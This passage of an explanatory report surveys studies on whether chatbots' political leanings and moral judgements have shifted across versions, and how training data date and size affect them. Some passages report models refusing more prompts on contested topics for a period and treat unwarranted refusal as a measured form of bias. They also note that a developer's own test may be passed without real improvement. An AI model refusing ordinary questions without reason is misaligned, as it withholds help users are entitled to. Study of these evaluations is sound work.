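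Comparing models at only two dates can't show whether a change was gradual or sudden. *Changing Tunes*, a paper at the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, instead asked models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI the same 200 questions every week for 36 weeks. The questions covered 12 political topics and were based on real changes in regulation. *Changing Tunes* found that the models generally stayed neutral but moved gradually to the right. The shift was small overall, larger for some topics and models, and often coincided with a new release. The models also hedged more over time.

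This is better evidence of a general shift than the GPT studies, because it covers three companies and doesn't rely on the Political Compass. But hedging could have produced some of the movement. If a model used to give only the liberal argument for a regulation and now adds a conservative objection, its answer moves right on most scales, even if it still supports the regulation. The choice of questions may matter too. If a government loosened a rule during the study, a model with newer information could describe a more right-wing policy without favouring it more than before.

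In a larger project, *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025), researchers asked 12 models more than 12,000 questions over more than 100 days. To track change, they converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning and measured how far that list was from the one for a reference answer. This method can detect changes on any subject, but the distance alone doesn't show whether an answer moved left or right.

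Some changes last only a few days. Metaxa and Engler run AI Watchman, a system that asks models about hundreds of contested topics each week. In September 2025, while the Texas legislature was debating limits on abortion medication, GPT-5 began refusing more prompts about abortion. Its refusal rate returned to normal a week later. GPT-4.1 may also have refused more questions about Israel in August 2025, during the war in Gaza. The timing may reflect company decisions, though Metaxa and Engler say it doesn't prove a causal link.

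Changes can also be concentrated in a few questions. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* tracked chatbots' ratings over 25 days and found that a minority of the presidential actions accounted for a disproportionate part of the drift. For most of the chatbots, ratings of a quarter of the actions moved by more than 0.6 to 0.7 points. The overall average can therefore stay stable while ratings on a particular issue change substantially.

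### The developers' own tests

OpenAI and Anthropic have built tests of political bias that rely on open-ended answers. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) compares two GPT-5 models with the older GPT-4o and o3 on about 500 prompts. For each of 100 topics, there are five questions, ranging from an emotionally charged liberal one to an emotionally charged conservative one. One of the GPT-5 models grades each answer from 0 to 1 on five kinds of bias:

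- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's political slant
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side of an issue where several are legitimate
- refusing to engage without a valid reason

The GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower for political bias than the earlier ones, whose worst scores were 0.107 for GPT-4o and 0.138 for o3. OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's actual responses showed any sign of political bias. That figure covers all uses of ChatGPT, most of which are not political.

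The scale doesn't distinguish left from right, so a lower score does not indicate a move to the right. A model that always argued the liberal side could score as badly as one that always argued the conservative side. But OpenAI found that charged liberal prompts distorted the models' answers more than charged conservative ones. If the liberal prompts distort GPT-5's answers less than they did earlier models', a left–right test might well show a rightward shift.

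The improvement itself also calls for caution. OpenAI built the test to train its models as well as to evaluate them, so newer models may do better on it without improving as much elsewhere. The company also used one of the models it was comparing as the grader. Brookings criticises OpenAI for publishing too little detail for outsiders to repeat the work.

Anthropic's test uses pairs of requests from opposite political sides. In an example from eWeek's *Anthropic: How to Spot AI Bias*, one prompt asks for an argument that the Affordable Care Act, the American health insurance law of 2010, strengthens healthcare, and the other for an argument that the law weakens it. A model counts as even-handed if it puts equal effort into both. According to Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025), the test also checks whether the model engages with opposing perspectives and how often it refuses.

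Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 scored 96%, GPT-5 scored 89% and Llama 4 scored 66%, according to Axios. Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both scored 95%. The two Claude scores are weak evidence about drift, because the models belong to separate product lines and neither succeeded the other.

Anthropic has reported bias assessments for each of its models since Claude Sonnet 3.7 in February 2025, and it told the Washington Post in June 2026 that it still tests for bias before every launch. These results could eventually help show whether its models have moved politically, but only if the company keeps the prompts and the grader the same. When Anthropic regraded 250 prompts with GPT-5 instead of Claude, the two graders' results differed most for Llama 4. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* explains that GPT-5 sometimes gave a pair of answers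 a good mark even though one of them sounded helpful without doing what the prompt asked. Changing the grader between releases could therefore make the models appear to have shifted when they hadn't.

### Two tests from 2026 that seem to disagree

In June 2026, the Washington Post reported that the model behind ChatGPT gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers. In October, Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden announced that most chatbots "stay in the political middle-ground" and that OpenAI's was the most neutral of the six it tested. Both tested recent models, so changes between model versions are unlikely to explain such a large difference.

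For *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (Schaul, 2026), the Post asked models the questions that Westwood, Hall and their colleagues had written for their survey of perceived slant, but told them to answer in no more than 30 words. A reporter then marked whether each answer contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. Gemini presented both sides more than 90% of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 57% of its answers and gave only the left-leaning side in the other 43%, according to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*. Grok 4.3 gave more right-leaning answers than any other model, but its purely left-leaning answers still outnumbered them.

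A 30-word limit leaves a model little room to present both sides of an issue. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left-wing bias?* repeated the test and removed its restrictions one at a time. The last step also removed questions about fringe positions, such as whether the United States should conquer territory for resources, and kept only questions on which at least 30% of Democrats favoured the left-leaning answer and at least 30% of Republicans favoured the right-leaning one.

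| Conditions | GPT-5.5: only left-leaning arguments | Claude Opus 4.8: only left-leaning arguments |
|---|---|---|
| The Post's published result | 80.0% | 43.3% |
| No word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% |
| No system prompt at all | 34.0% | 9.3% |
| No system prompt or fringe questions | 15.8% | 0% |

GPT-5.5 still leaned left on the questions remaining after the last step. A stricter scoring method classed 67.4% of its answers as at least somewhat left of centre, but only 10.5% as solidly left. It classed 81.1% of Claude's answers as favouring neither side. Two AI models did this scoring, and the author spot-checked the results. The Post's headline figure greatly overstates how one-sided ChatGPT is in ordinary use, but a milder lean to the left appears to be real.

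In *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026), the Chalmers team of Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues asked models for longer texts, such as speeches, policy briefs and letters. They combined 107 Swedish policy proposals with 77 writing tasks and worded each combination in a neutral, a favourable and an unfavourable way. This produced 24,717 prompts for each of six models, or 148,302 in total. Gemini 2.5 Flash rated each text on a five-point scale from purely in favour of the proposal to purely against it. Human coders had not finished a planned check when the paper was published.

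With the neutral wording, the OpenAI model wrote mostly balanced or ambivalent texts on 77 of the 107 proposals. All six models were closest to the centre-left Social Democrats, but the differences in distance between parties were not statistically significant, and Grok was almost as close to the centre-right Moderates.

The choice of country explains part of the disagreement with the Post. Bruinsma and colleagues point out that a similar study in the United States found every model closer to the Democrats than to the Republicans. Public healthcare and fairly high taxes have broad support in Sweden but divide American voters. A model that gives the same answers in both countries could therefore look centrist in Sweden and left-leaning in the United States.

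The Chalmers method also tends to place models near the centre. A "neutral" prompt could ask for an argumentative essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro, which invites the model to argue in favour. With this wording, no model wrote mostly against any proposal. On a scale from −2 (against) to 2 (in favour), the five models other than Grok averaged 0.83 on introducing a third legal gender and 0.79 on repealing the Gender Recognition Act. These proposals point in opposite political directions, so the models seem to have gone along with the prompt. Across many proposals, agreeing with both sides places them closer to the centre.

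The distance measure adds to the problem because it counts each party's position on a proposal as −2, −1, 1 or 2. A model that wrote balanced texts on everything would score 0 throughout and appear closest to whichever party had the fewest strong positions. The press release's statement that models "often end up somewhere towards the middle" is true of the scores but is weak evidence that the models favour centrist policies.

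A test of even-handedness can't settle the matter either, because a model can argue both sides well on request and still have a strong default position. In the Chalmers study, Grok argued for a proposal in 93% of cases when the wording was favourable and against it in 97% when the wording was unfavourable, which fits its high mark on Anthropic's test. With neutral wording, however, it was much more supportive than the other models of deporting people for minor offences and of banning burqas in public.

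### Is there a trend?

The main evidence for a rightward trend comes from *"Turning right"?*, the two related studies by Weber, Aksoy and their colleagues, and *Changing Tunes*. Of these, only *Changing Tunes* covers companies other than OpenAI. The Brookings test found no general movement, and Levy Yeyati and colleagues found that the newest of the three OpenAI models they tested was the furthest left. These results don't establish an industry-wide trend. The small shift in *Changing Tunes* is the most credible sign of one, but it covers less than nine months.

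Changes in model size make the comparisons harder to interpret. *Large Means Left* (Exler, Schutera and colleagues, 2025) put 38 statements from the Wahl-O-Mat, a German voting guide, to several open models. The study placed each model on a left–right scale according to its agreement with the parties in the Bundestag, with 0% as the centre and 100% as the far left. Models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, leaned left by 9% on average. Those with 32 billion leaned left by 14%, and the larger ones by 22%. The scale follows the seating order in parliament, which puts the Greens at the exact centre, but this doesn't affect the ranking of the models. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* found the same pattern with a different test.

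Exler and colleagues also compared Llama 2 with Llama 3 at similar sizes and found that the newer generation leaned about 3 percentage points further left. This is the opposite of the supposed trend and much smaller than the 13-point difference between the smallest and largest models. A company that replaced a large model with a small one could therefore produce an apparent shift to the right even if its training text, raters and rules hadn't changed. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't usually disclose the size of their leading models, so outsiders can't correct for this.

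If companies mostly replaced their models with larger ones, size alone should have pushed the scores left. Something stronger would then have to explain the rightward shifts in some studies, and greater hedging is an obvious candidate. Hedging changes the model's expressed values in a limited sense, because its answers convey less commitment, but it doesn't mean that the model now prefers more conservative policies.

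The political centre moves as well. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left-wing bias?* argues that Republican positions on subjects such as tariffs and birthright citizenship have changed so much that a model with fixed views would now look more left-wing. This would affect tests that compare answers with the parties' current positions, but not the Political Compass, whose scoring has stayed the same. The two kinds of test could therefore show the same model moving in opposite directions.

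### How much of the movement has a known cause?

None of the studies that found a shift in the mainstream models measured how much any particular cause contributed. Liu, Panwang and Gu suggested that the shift in ChatGPT could have come from changes in the training data, interactions with users or updates to the chatbot, as Desmarais reports in *ChatGPT may be shifting ‘rightward’ in political bias, study finds*. They also wrote that the shift was "not directly linked to changes in training datasets". But OpenAI keeps the details of its training data private, so outsiders can't rule out such changes as a cause.

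There is little evidence that users pulled ChatGPT to the right. The researchers noted that GPT-3.5 had more interactions with users than GPT-4 and also moved further, but with only two models, almost any other difference between them could explain the result equally well. A fixed version of a model also doesn't learn from its conversations, which can affect its successor's values only if the company uses them in training.

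*Changing Tunes* narrows the possibilities a little. The shifts often coincided with new releases, so the developers probably changed something then, but the timing can't show which of the changes in a release was responsible. Follow-up tests are no longer possible for some retired models. Timoneda had saved Grok 3's answers from February 2026, for example, but outsiders could no longer question the model by the time the study was written up.

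## Have their moral judgements moved as well?

Many moral questions, such as whether a driverless car should save its passengers or the people crossing the road, don't divide political parties. On some of these questions, models' answers have changed far more abruptly than their political views. Most of the sudden changes look like side effects of training. Models have also shifted more broadly away from valuing loyalty and authority. That shift is harder to explain, and culture may have played a part in it.

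### Whom a self-driving car should spare

The Moral Machine began as an online experiment in which millions of people decided whom a self-driving car should save in an unavoidable accident. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (Ahmad and Takemoto, 2024) put the same kind of dilemma to 52 models, which had to choose between two outcomes by answering "Case 1" or "Case 2". A program randomly varied whether the car had to swerve and who was at risk: people or pets, many or few, young or old, women or men, fit or unfit, of high or low social status, passengers or pedestrians, law-abiding or not. Most models answered 50,000 dilemmas, and many of the more expensive ones answered 10,000.

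The score, called the average marginal component effect, measures how much one feature influences the choice:

*effect of a feature = share of cases in which the model spares those with the feature − share in which it spares those with the opposite feature*

If a model chooses between women and men 1,000 times and saves the women 600 times, its score for gender is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. A score of 0 means gender makes no difference, and 1 means the model always saves the women. The other features vary at random, so the women are on average no younger or more law-abiding than the men, and the score reflects gender alone.

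The table shows some of the largest changes between versions, with the scores from the original human experiment for comparison.

| Model | Preference | Earlier version | Later version | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, March 2023 to January 2024 | law-abiding over law-breaking | 0.7 | about 0 | 0.3–0.4 |
| | women over men | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| | people over pets | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| | fit over unfit | −0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
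| Gemini 1.5 Flash, 001 to 002 | pedestrians over passengers | −0.7 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Claude Sonnet, 3 to 3.5 | pedestrians over passengers | −0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Claude Haiku, 3 to 3.5 | pedestrians over passengers | 0.5 | −0.4 | 0.1 |

GPT-3.5's preference for the law-abiding had disappeared by the June 2023 version and did not return. Several other scores also shrank towards zero, which could happen if the model chose at random more often. But the later versions still strongly favoured pedestrians over passengers (0.6), so they were not choosing entirely at random.

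Cultural change is a poor explanation for these results. GPT-4 came from the same company and hardly changed over the same months, and its score for the law-abiding stayed at about 0.6. Anthropic's Sonnet and Haiku models swapped positions on pedestrians and passengers within a year, and no single cultural trend would push them in opposite directions. Nothing obvious in public opinion in 2023 would make a model much less inclined to save people over pets, either.

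The changes have not consistently brought the models closer to human judgements. GPT-3.5 moved closer to people on gender and fitness but further away on pets. The update to Claude Sonnet brought it closer overall, while the update to Haiku took it further away.

### Ten basic values

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values covers a wider range of concerns than dilemmas about car crashes can. It identifies ten values: benevolence (the welfare of people close to you), universalism (the welfare of everyone, and of nature), self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity and tradition. Schwartz arranges them in a circle. Neighbouring values, such as benevolence and universalism, tend to go together, while opposite values, such as universalism and power, tend to conflict.

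In *Value Portrait*, Han, Choi and colleagues (2025) built a test of these values from everyday questions. They took 104 questions from chatbot logs, Reddit and the advice column Dear Abby, and had GPT-4o write five contrasting answers to each. Then 681 people rated how similar some of the answers were to their own thoughts and completed a standard questionnaire on Schwartz's values. An answer became a test item for benevolence if people who cared more about benevolence tended to rate it as more similar to their own thoughts. This way, the test doesn't rely on a researcher's guess about which value an answer expresses.

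A model rates the same answers on a six-point scale. Its score for a value is its average rating of that value's items minus its average rating of all items. If a model gives benevolence items 4.5 on average and all items 3.7, it scores 0.8 for benevolence. The table shows the scores of successive versions for three of the ten values.

| Model | Benevolence | Tradition | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
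| Mistral Small, September 2024 | −0.22 | −0.57 | −0.02 |
| Mistral Small, January 2025 | 0.92 | −0.74 | −0.20 |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | 0.79 | −0.35 | −0.30 |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | 0.66 | −0.42 | −0.30 |
| GPT-4o, November 2024 | 0.53 | −0.53 | −0.22 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 0.12 | 0.01 | −0.11 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.54 | −0.37 | −0.24 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.65 | −0.65 | −0.35 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with step-by-step reasoning | 0.95 | −0.46 | −0.37 |

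Mistral Small appears to have become far more benevolent in four months, but its way of answering changed too. On the benchmark's personality items, for which Han and colleagues report unadjusted averages, the older version's ratings were around 2 ("not like me") for every trait, while the newer version's averages were between 3.5 and 4.3. A model that rejects most of a set of contrasting answers isn't taking much of a moral position, and may just tend to deny that any answer resembles its "own thoughts". Subtracting the overall average only partly corrects for this, because ratings near the bottom of the scale have little room to differ.

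GPT-4o's changes were much smaller but more regular. Its benevolence score fell by 0.13 with each update, and its universalism score fell from 0.47 to 0.26 over the same six months. Turning on reasoning in Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed its benevolence score by 0.30, slightly more than GPT-4o's total decline in benevolence. A company that makes its next model reason for longer could therefore unintentionally change the values the model expresses.

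With each Sonnet release, positive scores mostly rose and negative scores mostly fell. Similarly, Han and colleagues found that large models distinguish more sharply between values than small ones, which rate nearly everything alike. The later Sonnets may only have become better at telling the items apart, as can happen on the Political Compass.

### Have values become more concentrated?

In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared models with people around the world on Schwartz's ten values. They asked 106 models 242 questions from the World Values Survey, each in 625 settings that varied the economic situation, social norms, hierarchy and risk to the community, for a total of about 150,000 queries per model. They then converted the answers from the models and from about 95,000 human respondents into scores for the ten values.

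One study reports that values became more concentrated over successive generations of GPT, Qwen and Llama models. When each model's answers were plotted as points, those for later generations were closer together. The study calls this "value crystallization" and attributes it to larger-scale pretraining and to post-training, which narrow the range of positions a model expresses.

The evidence for recent models is weaker than this suggests. The GPT comparison starts with GPT-2, a 2019 text predictor not trained as a chat assistant, so its survey answers would naturally be scattered. The study's measure of spread was 0.099 for GPT-3.5, 0.116 for GPT-4o, 0.080 for GPT-4.1 and 0.150 for GPT-5, so the newest of the four was the most spread out. The plots also reduce ten dimensions to two with a method that doesn't reliably preserve how spread out the points were.

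GPT models haven't clearly moved towards or away from the average person either. GPT-3.5 was 1.08 units from the human average, GPT-4o was 0.95 and GPT-5 was 0.97. All three distances are roughly twice the study's human benchmark of 0.53.

The two Schwartz-based studies also differ on GPT-4o's values. Zhang and colleagues found that its strongest values were stimulation, universalism and achievement. In *Value Portrait*, every dated version of GPT-4o scored highest on benevolence, close to zero on stimulation and well below zero on achievement. Zhang and colleagues used the World Values Survey, which wasn't designed around Schwartz's theory, so they had to decide which questions counted towards which value. A rise in "achievement" on one test may therefore not appear on another that uses the same word.

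### Moral foundations

Moral foundations theory, developed by the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and others, traces moral judgements to intuitions about care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and liberty. In the United States, liberals put more weight on care and fairness, while conservatives weigh all six more evenly.

In *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, Kirgis (2025) asked 21 models to judge 116 short scenes in which someone breaks a moral or social rule. In one test of loyalty, an employee jokes with competitors about how badly his company did last year. The models rated each act from 0 (not at all wrong) to 4 (extremely wrong), and Kirgis compared the ratings with those from an American survey published in 2015. On average, the models judged violations of care, fairness and liberty more harshly than the Americans did, and violations of loyalty, authority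 and sanctity less harshly, with the largest gap on loyalty.

For almost every company, the larger and more capable models were further from the American ratings and put less weight on loyalty and authority. A company's more capable models are usually also its newer ones, so this is the best candidate for a moral trend shared across companies. But the comparison can't separate the effect of newer text from that of size or post-training.

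Models from Meta, DeepSeek and xAI stayed closer to the American ratings. Some, such as Grok 3 and Llama 4 Scout, came out at about the same time as the OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models that were further away, so newer training text alone can't explain the pattern. Models from the same company also tended to cluster together. Each company's post-training could explain this, though Kirgis says the study can't establish it. He also suggests that scenes about loyalty may often involve a conflict with honesty, which developers deliberately encourage.

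Small shifts on loyalty and authority need particular caution. In *Mapping the Moral Foundations of Machines*, Oliver, Crawley and colleagues gave six chatbots 90 of these scenes five times within five hours, and the ratings for loyalty and authority were among the least consistent. Random variation could easily create an apparent change between two versions, though it wouldn't make the more capable models from several companies differ in the same direction.

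On Moral Machine dilemmas, by contrast, Ahmad and Takemoto found that larger open models were closer to human judgements. The two results may be compatible. Most people agree that a car should save more lives and put people before pets, and a very small model may fail to apply even these principles consistently. People disagree much more about how wrong it is to mock one's employer, so more capable models have no similarly obvious answer to converge on.

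Other comparisons cover more models but reveal less about the direction of change. According to Kaplan, Naser (2026) traced changes in moral values across the released versions of 14 models, but neither this study nor similar ones report the smallest change they could detect. *The Moving Target* compared three generations each of the Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma models on five benchmarks of trustworthiness. The average change from one generation to the next was well above what chance would produce, but this average ignores whether scores rose or fell, so it can't show a common trend.

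### Do the changes look like culture?

Moral change in human populations is usually slow. In Gallup's polls, American support for same-sex marriage rose from 27% in 1996 to 70% in 2021. Even this unusually fast shift in a moral view averaged less than 2 percentage points a year. The World Economic Forum (2019) describes research which found that the use of most virtue words, including "conscience" and "honesty", declined over the 20th century. In March 2023, GPT-3.5 spared the law-abiding 70 percentage points more often than law-breakers, but this gap had disappeared by June.

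Slow cultural change could produce sudden differences between model generations, since a new generation may be trained on several years of new text at once. This explanation doesn't fit GPT-3.5 or Gemini 1.5 Flash, which changed between updates within a generation, because developers usually make such updates without repeating pretraining. New example answers or ratings are a more likely cause. Bhatia and colleagues showed that example answers can change a model's stance early in post-training.

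The sizes of the changes don't match well either. Han and colleagues used data on 37,498 people from the European Social Survey, which also measures Schwartz's values. Women scored 0.11 points higher than men on tradition, and the difference on conformity was 0.02. GPT-4o's tradition score fell by 0.18 in six months, and Mistral Small's benevolence score rose by 1.14 in four months. The comparison is rough because people and models answered different questions, but Mistral's change is about ten times the gap between men and women on tradition, which is much too large for a few months of changing opinion to explain.

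The direction of the models' changes fits a cultural explanation better. In the same European data, younger people put less weight on tradition, conformity and security than older people do. If they keep these priorities as they age, the weight on tradition will gradually fall, as it did across successive versions of GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet. The models' move away from loyalty also resembles the "expanding circle", the idea that moral concern spreads from family to tribe, nation and eventually all of humanity. *Can Language Models Forecast Human Value Evolution?* (Ghenis, 2026) describes this as a pattern that philosophers have proposed for human moral progress.

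Training after pretraining could also move models in the same direction. Raters and company rules may reward answers that show concern for everyone, and few users want a chatbot to tell them to obey authority. Zhang and colleagues compared open models before and after training on example answers, which leaves the pretraining text unchanged. This training moved the models' values in every family they compared, but the direction depended on the family. It moved Qwen models almost straight towards the human average, but moved earlier Llama models in a very different direction.

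Training clearly explains the abrupt changes in the Moral Machine scores better than culture does. Mistral Small's jump probably also reflects a new way of answering. GPT-4o's gradual decline in benevolence is too small and too recent to tie to any cultural trend, and most likely came from its updates. Culture is still a serious possible explanation for the lower weight on loyalty and authority, but the models that show this most clearly differ from their predecessors in size and post-training as well as in the date of their training text.

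## Does the date of the training text change a model's values?

Training on text from another period can change the views a model expresses, at least when the gap is large. For example, a model trained only on text from before 1931 expresses disapproval of interracial marriage. But the text used to train a new chatbot is often only a year or two newer than its predecessor's, and much of it is the same. There is little evidence about gaps that short, and it is mostly indirect.

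### How web text changes

What people write changes with their opinions. In Gallup's polls, American support for same-sex marriage more than doubled in 25 years. But web text may not follow such polls closely, because people write most about what they dispute. *The Illinois Social Attitudes Aggregate Corpus (ISAAC)* (2026), a collection of Reddit comments about social groups, classed 49% to 74% of the comments as moralised, depending on the groups involved. Earlier estimates for everyday speech and personal social media posts were between 2% and 5%, although they used a narrower definition and covered all subjects. A model trained on Reddit therefore learns from more heated debates about social groups than most people ever take part in.

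Words also become more or less common. Rozado, Al-Gharbi and Halberstadt (2021), in *Prevalence of Prejudice-Denoting Words in News Media Discourse*, searched 27 million articles from 47 American news outlets for terms such as "racism" and "sexism". These terms became much more common during the 2010s, and the rise seemed to speed up after 2015. A model learns which words tend to appear together, so one trained on news from 2019 would connect more subjects with prejudice than one trained on news from 2009, even if journalists' opinions had not changed.

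The mix of sources changes too. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) examined which websites tell AI companies' crawlers to stay away. Within about a year, such instructions came to cover 5% of the text in C4, a widely used collection of web pages, and more than 28% of the text from its most important, actively maintained sources. Other publishers have sold licences. In 2024, OpenAI signed a deal with News Corp, which owns the Wall Street Journal and the New York Post, while the New York Times was suing OpenAI. A developer in that position could end up training on a larger share of conservative news even if no journalist's views had changed.

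The choice of training text can also affect a model's attitudes for reasons other than date. *Building Trust in Clinical LLMs* (2025) compared models trained on different collections and found that those trained on FineWeb, a large set of filtered web pages, tended to write more positively about every ethnic group. Models trained on a collection called HC4 wrote more neutrally.

Older writing dilutes all of these changes. *DatedGPT* (Yan, Tang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a web page that a crawler saved in 2015 may date from the 1990s. If a tenth of a new model's text is new, and that text supports some policy 10 percentage points more often than the old text does, support across the whole collection rises by only 1 point. This may be one reason why, more than half of the time, models' answers to undated survey questions in *ChronoCulture* (2026) were closest to a survey year before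 the newest one.

### Training the same model on different periods

Feng and colleagues directly tested the effect of training on text from a few years later. They collected left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning text from news sites and Reddit, then split each of the six collections at January 20, 2017, the day Donald Trump became president. They continued pretraining two older models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on either the earlier or the later text, and gave the resulting models the Political Compass Test.

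In most cases, the later text left the model further from the centre than the earlier text did. Feng and colleagues think the models picked up the growing polarisation of American politics. But models sometimes moved away from the side that had produced the text. RoBERTa was further left on economics when trained on later text from right-leaning Reddit forums than on earlier text from them, and GPT-2 gave a similar result with right-leaning news. Feng and colleagues suggest this might reflect hostility to the economic establishment among some of Trump's supporters.

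A commercial chatbot learns from left-leaning and right-leaning text together. If both kinds became more extreme after 2017, their effects could largely cancel out, leaving the chatbot's average position almost unchanged. The type of source also mattered in these experiments. Training on Reddit changed RoBERTa's social score more than training on news did (1.60 points on average against 0.64), but news changed its economic score more (0.90 points against 0.61). A developer who replaced some forum text with licensed news could therefore shift a model's social views even if both came from the same year.

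The design doesn't fully isolate the effect of the date either. After 2017, different people may have posted in the same forums, and the outlets may have covered different subjects.

Changes over several decades are easier to see. Madhusudan, Morabito and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuned LLMs are "Time Capsules" for Tracking Societal Bias Through Books*, collected 593 bestselling novels published between 1950 and 2019. They trained copies of Llama 3, Mixtral and Gemini 1.0 Pro, each on novels from a single decade. Each copy then completed sentences such as "The CEO of the company I am interviewing for is" 50 times each, and GPT-4 classified the people described.

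Models trained on novels from the 1950s put women in leadership roles in 8% of answers, compared with 22% for models trained on novels from the 2010s. References to same-sex relationships rose from 0% to 10% between the 1980s and the 2000s. But newer text didn't always produce more tolerant answers. Negative portrayals of Islam rose from 26% to 38% in the 2000s, a rise that Madhusudan and colleagues link to the September 11 attacks.

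These results concern which people a model portrays in a role, not its views on who should hold that role. A novel can portray a company run by men in order to criticise that arrangement. The experiment probably exaggerates the effect of the date on an ordinary chatbot, because the novels came last in training and were all from a single decade. In normal pretraining, they would be a tiny part of a mixture covering many decades.

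### How closely do models match their data?

Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, compared the stances in training text with those of the models trained on it. The comparison requires published training data, so they used three open models: Pythia, Falcon 2 and OLMo 3.

They took large random samples of documents and had language models classify each as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. Most documents had no political slant. Among those that did, left-leaning ones were more common in every collection. For eight policy issues, such as migration, the environment and the welfare state, they then calculated

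*stance of the data = (supporting documents − opposing documents) / (supporting documents + opposing documents)*

If 300 documents support a larger welfare state and 100 oppose it, the data's stance is 0.5. To find the models' own stances, Ceron and colleagues used 239 statements from European voting guides. They put each statement to a model in six forms with 12 instructions and sampled 30 answers for each combination, or 2,160 answers per statement.

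| Training data | Model | Left-leaning documents per right-leaning one | Correlation between data and model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Pile | Pythia | 2.55 | 0.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon 2 | 2.27 | 0.88 |
| Dolma 3 | OLMo 3 after pretraining | 1.77 | 0.92 |
| Example answers | OLMo 3 after learning from them | 6.28 | 0.96 |
| Preference data | OLMo 3 after learning from it | 4.46 | 0.93 |

The average correlation across all the pairs was 0.88, so models tended to support the policies that their training text supported most strongly. Pythia's correlation was not statistically significant, partly because the model gave so many invalid answers. OLMo 3 leaned in the same directions after pretraining as it did at the end of training, which suggests that post-training mostly reinforced stances it already had.

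The correlation of 0.88 is weaker evidence that the data determines a model's values than it may seem, because each correlation is based on only eight issues. For Falcon 2, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.46 to 0.98. Ceron and colleagues say that the result isn't causal, and that changing the data wouldn't necessarily change a model's stances in proportion. A correlation measures only whether two sets of numbers rise and fall together, so halving all of a model's stances would leave it unchanged.

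There is also little sign that a model matches its own data better than it would match someone else's. The pretraining collections agree with one another very closely, with an average correlation of 0.96. If OLMo 3 correlates at 0.92 with its own data, and that data correlates at 0.96 with another collection, then OLMo 3 must correlate with the other collection at no less than

*0.92 × 0.96 − √((1 − 0.92²) × (1 − 0.96²)) ≈ 0.77*

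and the true figure could be higher than 0.92. So the study can't easily distinguish a model that absorbed the stances of its own training text from one that absorbed views common to nearly all English text online.

The Pile was published in 2020 and Dolma 3 in 2025, yet the text in both leans toward the same side on all eight issues. The stances in Dolma 3 were about twice as strong on foreign policy and economic policy, and its ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning documents was lower. But the developers of the two collections also chose and filtered their sources differently, so the comparison doesn't show that the political leaning of the web itself changed.

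### Models trained only on old text

Isolating the effect of the training text's date would ideally mean training a model only on text from one period. Adapting a modern model to an older period doesn't achieve this. In *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025) asked GPT-4o to continue passages from books published between 1905 and 1914 in the same style. A program that estimates when a text was written dated most of the continuations to the 21st century. Further training on period passages produced imitations that the program couldn't distinguish from authentic text, but human experts could. When asked to pick the authentic passage out of four, the experts chose correctly 56% of the time and chose the specially trained model's imitation 30% of the time.

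A vintage model avoids the problem because it starts from scratch and learns only from text written before a chosen date. The largest described so far is talkie-1930, which Levine, Duvenaud and Radford trained on English books, newspapers, journals, patents and court decisions (*Introducing talkie*, 2026). They chose the end of 1930 as the cutoff because American copyright had expired on everything published by then. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues built TypewriterLM mostly from Harvard Library's digitised books (*A Language Model from 1913*, 2026). Their paper also describes Ranke-4B, a family of models by a group of economic historians. Kocur trained three small models on Polish text, mostly from periodicals (*Wieszcz-XIX*, 2026).

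| Model | Latest training text | Parameters | Size of text collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| talkie-1930 | 1930 | 13 billion | 260 billion tokens |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.24 billion | 54 billion tokens |
| Ranke-4B | 1913 to 1946, depending on the version | 4 billion | 80 billion tokens |
| Wieszcz-XIX, largest version | 1918 | 0.35 billion | about 7 billion tokens |

A token is a word or part of a word. Even the largest of these models is far less capable than a current chatbot, so a difference between their answers could come from old values or from weak reasoning. Levine and colleagues therefore trained a "modern twin" of talkie on FineWeb, with the same architecture and the same amount of computation.

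*Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could identify missing sentences and phrases from texts published between 1831 and 1930. The vintage model gave the highest probability to a correct answer 39.5% of the time, and its twin 18.2%. The test measures how well each model fits the language of the period, but doesn't cover values.

Even the twins differ in more than the date of their text. Books, patents and court decisions contain different opinions from web pages written in the same year. The old text is also full of errors from the software that converts scanned pages. In a separate experiment, Levine and colleagues found that a model trained on text converted this way learned 30% as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions. Simple cleaning raised this to about 70%. Both differences would affect any comparison of the twins' values.

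### What vintage models approve of

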